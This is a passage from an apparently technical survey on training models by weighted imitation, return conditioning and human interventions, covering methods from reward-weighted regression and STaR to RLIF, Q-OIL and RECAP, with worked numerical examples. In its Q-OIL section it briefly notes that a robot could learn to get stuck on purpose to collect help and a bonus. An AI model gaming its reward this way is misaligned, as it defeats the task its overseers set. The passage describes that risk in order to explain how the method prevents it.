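| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.999 |

B's score is twice A's, so each round of copying doubles the odds of B over A. Repeated rounds therefore approach the policy that always gives the rater's favorite answer, even though each round is ordinary supervised learning.

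Reward-weighted regression is closely related to the policy gradient. At the start, the cloning push toward 0.5/0.5/0 is −0.10, +0.20 and −0.10. The policy gradient for the halved scores is −0.06, +0.12 and −0.06, which is the same push multiplied by the average score of 0.6. The policy gradient takes a small step in this direction and then samples new answers, while reward-weighted regression trains until it matches the weighted copy before sampling again.

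The new answers are essential, because a learner that keeps training on the first round's answers stays at 0.5/0.5/0. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes this point about language models. Leaving out negative examples gives the objective an upper limit, which prevents the catastrophic failures that negative examples can cause. But it also keeps the policy near the one that produced the data, which limits progress until the model generates new answers.

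Reward-weighted regression also depends on where zero falls on the score scale. If we add 1 to each halved score, the first copy's probabilities are 0.56/0.38/0.06, and the odds of B against A rise by only a third. This is awkward for reward models because their scores have no natural zero.

Exponential weights solve this problem, since a constant added to every score cancels. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) weights each action by exp(λ · advantage). The advantage is the return (the total reward that follows the action) minus the average return for that situation. Without subtracting the average, a prompt whose answers score 9 or 10 would count about 8,000 times as much at λ = 1 as a prompt whose answers score 0 or 1.

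For a single prompt, weighting the original policy's outputs exponentially by reward gives the policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original policy. RL and weighted cloning can therefore have the same target policy, but RL minimizes the reverse KL to it, while cloning minimizes the forward KL.

The simplest weighting, rejection sampling, gives weight 1 to attempts worth keeping and 0 to the rest. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning, is trained on the attempts that reach the right answer, and repeats the process. If a filter accepts A and B in the example, the first copy's probabilities are 0.67/0.33/0, and further rounds change nothing because every answer now passes. Cloning the better of two sampled answers instead gives 0.48/0.51/0.01, and repeating this moves the model toward always answering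 B.

*Agent Q* (2024) reports that filtered fine-tuning is simple and fairly successful but tends to do worse than standard RL, particularly in reasoning. Current systems often use it as a stage before RL. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a model that operates computers and learns from task recordings that passed a check. To avoid drift, each round of SFT restarts from the same base model and uses all the recordings collected so far. RL begins when further rounds stop improving the model.

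### Reinforcement learning as copying one's own successes

Song and colleagues showed that RL with rewards of 0 or 1 fits a model to its own successes. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, gives a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time nine times as much weight as one it solves 10% of the time. MaxRL, which Song and colleagues build on, weights all prompts equally.

In practice, MaxRL samples N answers per prompt and divides the weight of each correct one by the observed success rate. A prompt then has an average weight of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the true success rate. With 16 answers, the average weight is 0.81 for the hard prompt and almost exactly 1 for the easy one. With one answer, it equals p, and MaxRL is the same as REINFORCE.

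The table shows what the model copies in each kind of training.

| Training | Prompts | What the model copies |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None | General text |
| Midtraining | None | Selected text |
| SFT | Instructions | Demonstrations |
| MaxRL | Tasks, counted equally | Its own successes |
| REINFORCE | Tasks, weighted by success rate | Its own successes |
| REINFORCE with graded scores | Tasks, weighted by average score | Its own answers, weighted by score |
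| TailRL | Tasks, counted equally | Its own answers above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds |

REINFORCE with graded scores has the target 0.5/0.5/0 for the three answers, the same as one weighted copy. TailRL's target is 0.33/0.67/0. TailRL keeps A and B in the proportions 0.67 and 0.33 when the threshold is below 0.5, and keeps only B when the threshold is higher.

Because every row uses the same likelihood loss, a model can train on several kinds of data at once. Song and colleagues call this unified training and compared it with the usual sequence of stages. In one experiment, a model with 124 million parameters had to work out from clues which floor each person lives on. Worked solutions covered some kinds of clue, and the RL problems combined them in new ways. Staged training used the worked solutions between pretraining and RL, while unified training mixed them into both.

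The chosen staged model solved 24.5% of puzzles with 8 or 9 people, 16.9% with 10 or 11, and 5.6% with 12, a size that neither approach had trained on. The best unified models scored higher on all three size groups after the same number of RL updates. However, Song and colleagues tried at least 25 unified mixtures and only six staged configurations, so unified training had more chances to produce a high score. Staged training was also more accurate at medium compute budgets on the two sizes used in RL.

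The difference in forgetting was much larger. Before RL, the chosen staged model had a loss of 12.4 per token on ordinary text, compared with 2.54 for the unified models. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give 10.8, so the staged model had become worse than random guessing. Even the staged model that forgot least had a loss of 4.1.

A second experiment used a model with 760 million parameters and a more realistic mixture of web text, math, code and reasoning. The staged model learned from this mixture before RL on math problems, and the unified model learned from it during RL. The table gives average accuracy on two math and two coding benchmarks, accuracy on the science test SciQ, and the change in loss on held-out text from the mixture.

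| Model | Math | Coding | SciQ | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.2% | 16.5% | 51.0% | 0 |
| Staged | 24.2% | 20.6% | 53.0% | +0.047 |
| RL without the mixture | 24.8% | 20.3% | 50.2% | +0.074 |
| Unified, 2% of tokens from the mixture | 24.0% | 15.4% | 67.0% | −0.127 |

Unified training preserved general knowledge and left math accuracy about the same, but at first it made coding worse. After a further round of RL on coding, a unified model with 5% of its tokens from the mixture scored 25.0% and 32.7% on the two coding benchmarks, compared with 22.9% and 29.8% for the staged model.

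These benefits seem to come from mixing the data rather than from writing RL as likelihood training. InstructGPT had already combined RL with a likelihood loss on pretraining text. On puzzles with 10 or 11 people, Song and colleagues often got better results by weighting the two losses separately than by using the shared loss on the same data.

Comparing MaxRL with REINFORCE tests the likelihood view more directly, because the two methods copy the same successes but weight the prompts differently. In all six settings tested, MaxRL solved more math problems at least once in 32 attempts. With 2% of tokens from the mixture, MaxRL solved 69.6% and REINFORCE 67.7%. We would expect this if MaxRL gives hard prompts more weight. However, REINFORCE retained more of what the model had learned earlier.

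### Supervised fine-tuning as a lower bound

SFT on selected examples can also raise a score when the examples come from another policy. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that it maximizes a lower bound on the RL objective when the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Let ref be the policy that produced the examples before filtering. If ref sometimes gives every answer that π gives, the expected reward is

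J(π) = E[ r(y) · π(y) / ref(y) ], with y drawn from ref.

Every positive number u satisfies u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to π(y) / ref(y) gives

J(π) ≥ E[ r(y) · (1 + log( π(y) / ref(y) )) ].

Only log π(y) depends on the policy, and r(y) removes the failures. Maximizing the right-hand side is therefore SFT on the successes.

Suppose a checker accepts A and B, and the demonstrator is ref. A policy that gives A with probability 0.67 and B with probability 0.33 succeeds every time, and the bound is 0.99. A policy that always gives B also succeeds every time, but its bound is minus infinity because it never gives A. SFT on successes therefore still trains the learner to copy the demonstrator's mixture of good answers, even though the checker accepts either one.

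Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving the examples importance weights. Their method, iw-SFT, scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 and was competitive with more advanced RL algorithms.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the same framework to Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method proposed in *On the Generalization of SFT*. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the model's own probability of that token, so unlikely tokens count less. Zhu and colleagues prove that this gives a tighter bound than SFT, but that the model can drift as training concentrates on examples to which it already assigns high probability.

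The three answers show where the drift leads. If we apply DFT to whole answers, its gradient is

sum over y of p(y) · π(y) · ∇log π(y),

where p(y) is the demonstrator's probability. This is the policy gradient with p(y) as the reward. The learner earns 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, so it ends up always answering A. DFT therefore doesn't stop at the demonstrator's probabilities, as cloning does, but sharpens them.

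Anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) adds a small KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Zhu and colleagues tested it on medical questions with Llama-2-7B and on math with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average accuracy by number of training examples.

| Method | Medical, 10,000 | Medical, 100,000 | Math, 10,000 | Math, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4% | 31.4% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
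| SFT | 33.4% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| SFT with the KL penalty | 31.0% | 31.9% | 16.8% | 19.2% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 38.1% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| ASFT | 42.0% | 40.0% | 28.8% | 30.5% |

The penalty did not improve ordinary SFT, so ASFT's lead comes from combining the penalty with DFT's weights. But with 30,000 math examples, DFT scored slightly higher than ASFT, 27.7% to 27.2%. DFT's large gains on math fit the earlier observation that sharpening helps when a model's most likely answer is usually right.

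One can also do the reverse and use the imitation loss as a reward for RL. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, let a model write its reasoning and then reward the model with the log-probability it gives to a reference answer. The gradient combines a policy gradient for the reasoning with an SFT gradient for the answer.

On math problems with short answers, this reward led to success rates at least comparable to those from a correctness reward, and the models predicted the reference answers much better. For long answers without a checker, it only matched SFT. The reasoning also became very short and stayed that way, so the model had largely gone back to plain imitation.

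Using the probability instead of its logarithm failed on long answers. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Raising each token's probability to 0.55 increases the answer's log-probability by 19, but its probability is still practically zero.

### Asking for a high return

Filtering discards failed attempts. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed learning from all of them by making the return an input. The policy learns to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the return that followed. After training, the user asks for a high return. The loss is

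−E[ log π(a | s, g) ],

where g is the return. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022), Bayes' rule gives the policy that minimizes this loss:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

β is the policy that produced the data. An action becomes more likely if it led to the requested return more often than average.

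In the example with three answers and halved scores, asking the model for a score of 1 produces B, asking for 0.5 produces A, and asking for 0 produces C. One round of supervised learning is therefore enough to reach the policy of always choosing B, which weighted copying only approaches.

If the data record only passes and failures, conditioning and weighting can give the same result. For example, if each answer's probability of passing is half its score, conditioning on a pass gives probabilities of 0.5/0.5/0, the same as imitating the data once with each answer weighted by its score.

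Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied conditioning to language models in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored passages of training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. After training, they gave the model the "good" marker and had it continue from there. The model can learn grammar and facts from the bad passages without learning to imitate them after the "good" marker.

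For longer tasks, the best-known example is *Decision Transformer* by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021). Their model predicts each action from the previous situations and actions and from the return still to come. If the user asks for 100 points and the first action earns 10, the next request is for 90. The model learns entirely from recordings, which is called offline RL.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) reports that the Decision Transformer was competitive with methods that estimate the value of each action. It also describes a later finding, from *RvS* (2021), that a simple two-layer network can do better with a fraction of the computation. *RvS* conditions on the average future reward per step and counts the missing steps as zero when a run ends early. Otherwise a run that ended after ten good steps would look as good as one that continued for a hundred.

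Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran a broader comparison of two cloning, two value-based and two return-conditioned methods on simulated robot data. The value-based methods did best on most datasets, especially in mazes where the recorded behavior was very random. The Decision Transformer did best on 25 human recordings of a task with a pen, where one of the value-based methods was unstable. With 5,000 expert recordings of the same task, the value-based methods recovered.

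### When a high return was luck

Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always gives 5. If the recordings contain both equally often, every run with a reward of 10 was a gamble. Asking the model for a reward of 10 therefore selects the gamble, whose average reward is only 1. More data doesn't help, because the model has correctly learned which action came before a reward of 10, while the user wanted the action with the highest average reward.

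Asking for 5 would select the safe action, but the user would have to know that 5 is the best achievable average. In other cases no request works. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the return is always 0 or 1. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Both actions then produce the same number of successes in the data, so asking for 1 selects each half the time. The resulting policy succeeds 50% of the time, while always choosing the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

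Weighted copying with new attempts solves this second problem. The learner first chooses the good action 50% of the time, then 90%, then 99%. It also favors the safe action over the gamble, because weighting runs by reward gives the gamble an average weight of 1 and the safe action a weight of 5.

Exponential weights can cause the same problem again if they are calculated from the return of a single run. At λ = 0.1, the safe action has a weight of 1.65 and the gamble has an average weight of 1.17. At λ = 1, the safe action has a weight of 148 and the gamble has an average of about 2,200, because the rare win dominates the average. The learner can avoid this by estimating each action's average return before it calculates the weight.

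Filters can also keep lucky attempts, such as a right answer that a language model guessed after faulty reasoning. SFT then teaches the model that faulty reasoning. Rewarding judge models only for their verdicts has the same effect.

Paster and colleagues fix return conditioning by averaging out luck. Their method, ESPER, has three steps:

1. A network sorts the recorded runs into groups. Training rewards groups that help predict the agent's actions, and penalizes groups that help a second network predict what the environment does next.
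2. Each run gets its group's average return in place of its own.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average.

In the example, the group of gambles has an average of 1 and the group of safe actions has an average of 5, so asking for the highest available return now selects the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a small gambling task, on Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes leaves one column open, and on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. They compared it with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-based method. The best possible average return is 1 in each task.

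| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about the Decision Transformer on Connect Four, since its text says the agent achieves no more than 0.2. The results for 2048 illustrate the theory best. Increasing the data from 250,000 to five million steps brought ESPER closer to its target returns but did not improve the Decision Transformer. However, ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings.

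### When high returns are too rare

Without luck, conditioning still needs recordings of the return that the user requests. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the policy's average return falls short of the request by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

Here ε is the chance that a step doesn't have its usual outcome, α is the share of runs that achieved the requested return, and H is the number of steps. Each step earns at most 1 point. In a ten-step task where 1% of runs achieve the requested return, an ε of one in ten thousand limits the shortfall to about 1 point. With an ε of one in a thousand, the limit is about 10 points, the largest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

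If ε is zero and α is positive, the policy achieves the requested return. But α can be tiny. In one example, the data come from an agent that can enter a good room or a bad one. The good room offers 1 point per step for an action that the agent takes 10% of the time. The bad room offers half a point per step for an action that the agent takes 50% of the time. A return of 3 is about 16 times as likely to come from the bad room, so a policy asked for 3 mostly enters that room. Only requests above H/2 favor the good room, and in a 20-step task such returns occur less than once in ten billion runs.

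Value-based methods avoid this problem because they learn from single steps. They need only enough examples of the good room's action to learn that it earns a point, and can then plan to repeat it. They can also combine parts of different runs, which researchers call stitching. Suppose some recorded walks go from home to the station and then the wrong way, while others go from the office through the station to the museum. A value-based method can find a route from home to the museum. A return-conditioned policy can't learn from these recordings which first step from home leads to the museum, because no walk from home reached it.

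Brandfonbrener and colleagues confirmed the importance of α in a simulation where a point had to reach a goal. The recordings came from a random walk that drifted toward one corner. When the reward rose gradually near the goal, the return-conditioned methods did well, though not as well as the better value-based method. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no recorded run had a positive return, and the policies never learned to achieve one.

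Cloning only the highest-scoring runs has a similar limit, since it can only copy runs that are already in the data. Conditioning on the return can have an advantage because it also learns from lower-scoring runs, for example how to move without falling. But it must learn how to act for every return, which may require a larger network.

Recent work keeps the conditional policy but changes the quantity it conditions on. The robot model π*0.6 uses an estimate of the advantage instead of the return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conditions the policy on several returns, so a user can request a level for each objective. Good coverage is then harder to get, because data with some high-reward runs and some safe runs may contain none that are both.

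## Human interventions and corrections

Weighted copying and return conditioning need a score for every attempt. Robots that practice in the real world often have no such score, but a person may watch them and take over when something goes wrong. The person's corrective action is a demonstration that the learner can copy, and the decision to step in is an evaluation, because it implies that the learner was doing badly. Not stepping in is also an evaluation, since it suggests that the learner was doing well enough. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a formalism that covers both corrections and comparisons. Most algorithms, however, treat the demonstration and the evaluation separately, and some use only one.

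### Copying the corrections

DAgger uses only the demonstrator's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches.
2. Ask the demonstrator which action is right in each of them.
3. Add these answers to all earlier data, train a new policy on everything by supervised learning, and return to step 1.

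DAgger uses the same loss as behavioral cloning, but trains on situations the learner encounters. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game, where a person supplied the actions to imitate, and on Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planner supplied them.

Luo and colleagues explain that with DAgger, error grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically. For the clone that never recovered from a mistake, doubling the task's length nearly quadrupled the number of ruined steps. Suppose a DAgger learner also makes one mistake per thousand steps but has learned to recover within five steps. It then ruins about 0.5 steps of a 100-step task and 1 step of a 200-step task. This improvement depends on recovery being possible. If the first mistake takes the car over a cliff, no label can help, so quadratic growth can remain in the worst case.

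Step 2 is hard for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that someone who gives steering commands while the learner controls the car doesn't feel their effect, so the controls seem to lag and the labels get worse. In their human-gated version, the person takes full control whenever they see fit, and the learner copies only what they do while in control. HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for the policy's uncertainty, which helps predict where the finished policy will do badly. In tests that included a real car, policies trained with HG-DAgger drove better than those trained with DAgger or cloning.

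The timing of takeovers can also affect how much each example counts. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues note that people tend to take over where a robot arm has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as lining up a part with a hole, and hand back control afterward. Their method therefore treats the intervention signal as an implicit reward and uses it to weight examples in supervised learning.

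### Learning from the absence of intervention

A learner that copies only corrections learns to recover from mistakes but not to avoid them. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rally car that skids toward the edge of the track until an expert steers it back. Besides learning how to steer back, the learner should conclude that the middle of the track is better than the edge.

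Their algorithm, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action and picks the cheapest one. It sorts the recordings into three overlapping groups, each with its own condition:

- Actions that the expert let pass are good enough, so their cost should be at most zero.
- The learner's last actions before a takeover are bad, so their cost should be above zero.
- During a takeover, the expert's action should cost less than any other.

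The first two conditions use the expert's judgment, and the third uses the expert's actions. The total loss is

evaluation loss + w · imitation loss,

where w sets how much copying counts. An action that the expert let pass adds nothing to the evaluation loss if its cost is −0.5, but adds 0.5 if its cost is +0.5. On real and simulated driving tasks, EIL learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute.

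The evaluation in EIL is coarse. If the supervisor in the three-answer example stops only answer C, A and B both count as good enough, and the learner has no reason to prefer B. Spencer and colleagues accept this limit because in many tasks the expert only wants to be able to leave the learner alone.

### RLIF: the intervention as a reward

EIL still assumes that the corrections are nearly optimal. Luo and colleagues drop this assumption in RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback). Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding such situations, which is what it should learn.

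In RLIF, the step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and all other steps get 0. The learner uses RL to maximize this reward. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to an intervention still carries a discounted penalty of 0.59 if it comes five steps before the penalized step, so a car can learn to slow down well before its driver has to brake. The person's actions go into the training data, but the loss has no term for imitating them.

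For their simulations, Luo and colleagues needed a model of when people intervene. They give the simulated person a policy for acting and a separate value function for judging. The person steps in with probability 0.95 if

value of the person's action > value of the learner's action + δ,

and otherwise with probability 0.05. A small δ describes someone who intervenes over slight differences.

To apply this model to the three answers, suppose the demonstrator supervises the learner, judges answers by the rater's scores, and has δ = 0. Ignoring the 5% errors, they stop A 30% of the time, because that is how often they would have given B. They stop C 90% of the time and never stop B. RLIF therefore learns to always answer B and scores 2, while DAgger copies the demonstrator's answers and scores 1.2. But if δ is 1, the demonstrator never stops A either, so RLIF can't distinguish A from B.

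Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a simulated hand that turns a pen and on two simulated walking robots, with three experts of different skill for each task. The table shows results for the strongest and weakest experts. A score of 100 matches the performance of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | Best DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
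| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Luo and colleagues report that RLIF is on average two to three times as good as the best DAgger variant. The nine ratios average about 2.3, which fits this claim, but most of the advantage comes from weak experts. With the strongest experts, RLIF's score ranged from slightly below the best DAgger variant's to 26% above it.

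Random interventions don't indicate which actions are bad. Averaged over the three experts, they lowered RLIF's score from 78 to 35 on the pen task, from 104 to 67 on the walker and from 109 to 91 on the hopper. The scores may not have fallen further because takeovers still add the expert's actions to the data. On the walker, the score with random interventions was lower when the expert was less skilled, as it would be if the learner were mostly copying the expert.

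The simulated experts could be poor at the task and still judge it well, because their value function was separate from their policy. RLIF's scores with weak experts therefore show how good judgment can help when the expert lacks skill. When Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate, the learned policies got worse.

The theory for RLIF limits its lost reward to the shortfall of the expert's policy or of the policy behind the expert's judgments, whichever is smaller, plus an error term. The limit for DAgger always uses the expert's policy. If the expert's policy falls 40 points short of the optimum and the judging policy falls 5 short, the limit is 5 points for RLIF and 40 for DAgger, plus the same error term. The actual losses may be lower than these limits.

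RLIF also worked with a real person and a real robot arm. It learned to insert a peg with a 1.5-millimeter tolerance in six rounds (20 minutes), and then succeeded every time. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, and succeeded 95% of the time.

### Modeling why a person steps in

RLIF only needs to know that an intervention happened. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to model the reasons. If a robot arm moves quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a counter, a person is likely to step in because they expect the robot to break it. They are less likely to do so if the jar is plastic. In MILE, the probability that a person with a particular correction in mind intervenes is

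Φ( Q(person's action) − expected Q(robot's action) − c ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. The expectation is over the actions the person thinks the robot might take, because they must decide before seeing what it does. If the correction is worth 2, the expected robot action is worth 1 and the effort is 0.5, the probability that the person takes over is 69%. If the expected action is worth 1.9 and the other values stay the same, the probability falls to 34%.

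MILE assumes that the person chooses better actions exponentially more often, so a difference in Q equals a difference in log-probability, as in the implicit rewards of language models. It therefore doesn't learn Q separately, and uses the policy's probabilities to predict when the person will intervene. Training gives equal weight to predicting the interventions and to copying the corrections. Long stretches without intervention also shape the policy, because its probabilities have to account for the person's choice not to intervene.

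MILE thus learns from the evaluation signal through supervised learning, much as a reward model learns from raters' choices. But the assumption about how people choose can be wrong, as it is for the demonstrator in the three-answer example.

On a real robot, MILE learned to push an octagonal block through a tight hole, reaching 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. The other imitation methods barely improved on the initial policy. In a study with ten people, MILE also predicted interventions better than a neural classifier. The simulation results are less informative, because the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own model.

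### Turning one takeover into several comparisons

One takeover usually corrects the learner in only a few situations. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, get more from it by forecasting where the learner was heading. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action, and a simple model predicts its path for the next ten steps, or one second of driving.
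2. The person sees the predicted path on a screen and takes over if it leads to trouble.
3. PPL assumes that the person would prefer the correction to the learner's action in the current situation and in the first few predicted ones, four of them in the driving tests.
4. The policy learns from these comparisons with a loss similar to DPO's, and also copies the corrections by ordinary cloning.

The comparisons in step 3 are guesses, because the person judged only the predicted path. Steering left now may avoid a parked car, but steering left four steps later may be too late or unnecessary. Looking further ahead covers more dangerous situations but makes the guesses less reliable. In the driving tests, four steps worked best.

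With real people supervising a simulated car for 10,000 steps, PPL reached the destination in 76% of test drives. The next-best method reached it in 46%, and EIL in 1%. PPL also needed 2,900 steps of human control, the fewest of any method, while the others needed 3,200 to 6,900.

Further tests, with a trained policy in place of the person, help explain the gain:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
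| Comparisons and cloning (PPL) | 81% |
| Cloning the corrections only | 42% |
| Copying the corrections in the predicted situations | 36% |
| Comparisons only | 4% |

Copying the corrections in the predicted situations did worse than not using those situations at all. PPL's advantage therefore depends on contrasting the correction with the action the person rejected. Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and acknowledge that their method assumes optimal corrections.

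### What people actually do

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions by recording eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. It used a separately trained value function to judge both the robot's actions and the people's corrections.

The robot's actions just before takeovers were hardly worse than its actions at other times. People instead tended to step in when the robot had made little progress for a while. RLIF's model compares single actions, so it misses this pattern. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore propose a model in which an intervention becomes likely when the robot's situation has improved too little over the last several steps. They tested both models on recordings that they had not used to fit them:

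| Model | Predicted interventions that happened | Actual interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the true rate | 8% | 8% |
| Bad single action, as in RLIF | 11% | 45% |
| Stalled progress | 18% | 61% |

A model based on stalled progress predicts interventions better, but much of their timing remains unexplained, since more than four out of five of the interventions it predicts do not occur.

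The corrections were often poor. A typical corrective action implied a route to the goal that was 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for full demonstrations. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Some corrections also followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. This is evidence against copying corrections as if they were expert demonstrations.

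Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. The learner gets a reward for completing the task, unlike in the original RLIF, and a small bonus for each step under human control. RL normally passes rewards back to earlier actions, so a robot could learn to get stuck in order to receive help and the bonus. Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. The estimate that guides the policy includes the bonus for the current step, but it takes the value of all later steps from a second estimate that includes only the task reward. The bonus therefore can't flow back to the mistake that caused the takeover. As interventions become rarer, the bonus fades from the training data by itself.

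RLIF penalizes the step before a human takes over, while Q-OIL rewards the steps during the takeover. When four people supervised simulated robots, Q-OIL learned faster than the other methods, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. On a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of other RL methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

The clearest test of the bonus compares Q-OIL with the same algorithm without the bonus. Both started from a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 15 of 30 attempts, and the version without the bonus never did. At pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other version in three, a difference that could be due to chance.

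### Practice with an advantage label

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in _π*0.6_, combine demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts in one training method. They work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and the paper is named after the VLA model they trained. Their method, RECAP, has three steps, which they can repeat:

1. The robot attempts the task. People record whether each attempt succeeded and may take over to correct mistakes.
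2. A value function learns from all the data to predict how long the robot still needs to finish the task.
3. The policy learns from the same data by supervised learning, with a label for each action that tells it whether the action was good.

The label comes from the advantage, which compares the robot's progress with the prediction. Suppose the robot loses one point per step and the value function predicts 100 more steps. If the value function predicts 85 more steps after ten steps, the robot is five steps ahead of the prediction, and the advantage is +5. If the robot has dropped a shirt and the new prediction is 130, the advantage is −40. RECAP labels actions as good when their advantage is above a threshold. After training, it gives the policy the "good" label as input, just as a return-conditioned policy is given a high return.

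The policy that results can go further than its label. If π(a | s, good) is the policy with the label and π(a | s) the one without it, RECAP's general formula is

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · ( π(a | s, good) / π(a | s) )^λ.

At λ = 1, this is the policy with the label. Larger values exaggerate the difference between the policy with the label and the policy without it, as reward extrapolation does in distillation. Amin and colleagues chose labels over policy gradients because the way their model generates movements doesn't readily give the probability of an action. They chose labels over weighted copying because weighting largely discards bad attempts.

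RECAP labels every human correction as good, whatever its estimated advantage, on the assumption that experts correct well. When that assumption fails, the policy can score lower. In the example with three answers, suppose half the data are the learner's own answers and half are corrections, and both contain A, B and C with the demonstrator's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only B scores above the average of 1.2. If every label is based on the advantage, the policy always answers B when asked for a good answer. If all corrections are labeled good, it answers A and B 46% of the time each and C 8% of the time, and scores 1.38. Such labels would often have been wrong for the corrections made by participants in the Q-OIL study, though trained operators with better controls may correct more skillfully.

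Amin and colleagues first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then let it practice folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These results come from using demonstrations, practice and corrections together, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

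## Whether imitation and approval are one target or two

RECAP trains a robot on demonstrations, corrections and its own attempts with a single supervised loss. Such mixtures can work whether or not imitation and approval are the same target. The difference matters when the two conflict, as with the demonstrator who usually gives answer A and the rater who prefers B. Arguments that they are one target usually start from a formula that covers both, so we need to check whether that formula leads to the same policy in both cases.

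### Demonstrations and judgments as noisy choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options. The person tends to choose options that lead to more reward:

P(c) = exp( k · r(ψ(c)) ) / sum over all options c′ of exp( k · r(ψ(c′)) ).

The grounding function ψ turns each option into a robot trajectory, because the reward r applies only to trajectories. The number k measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At k = 0 they choose at random, and when k is very large they nearly always choose the best one.

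In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on display, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated, and the formula becomes that of maximum-entropy IRL. Corrections and shutdowns need a less obvious grounding:

| Feedback | Options | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Every push the person could give the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
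| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping and staying put, or finishing the planned path |

Switching a robot off is therefore a comparison between stopping and continuing, and the robot can infer that its plan had a low reward.

The formula can fail when the demonstrator and the rater are the same person. Suppose someone demonstrates A twice as often as B but picks B over A in 73% of comparisons. No single reward explains both, because changing k changes the strength of a preference but not its direction. If a robot learns from equal numbers of these demonstrations and comparisons, with k = 1, the best-fitting reward is only 0.13 points higher for B than for A.

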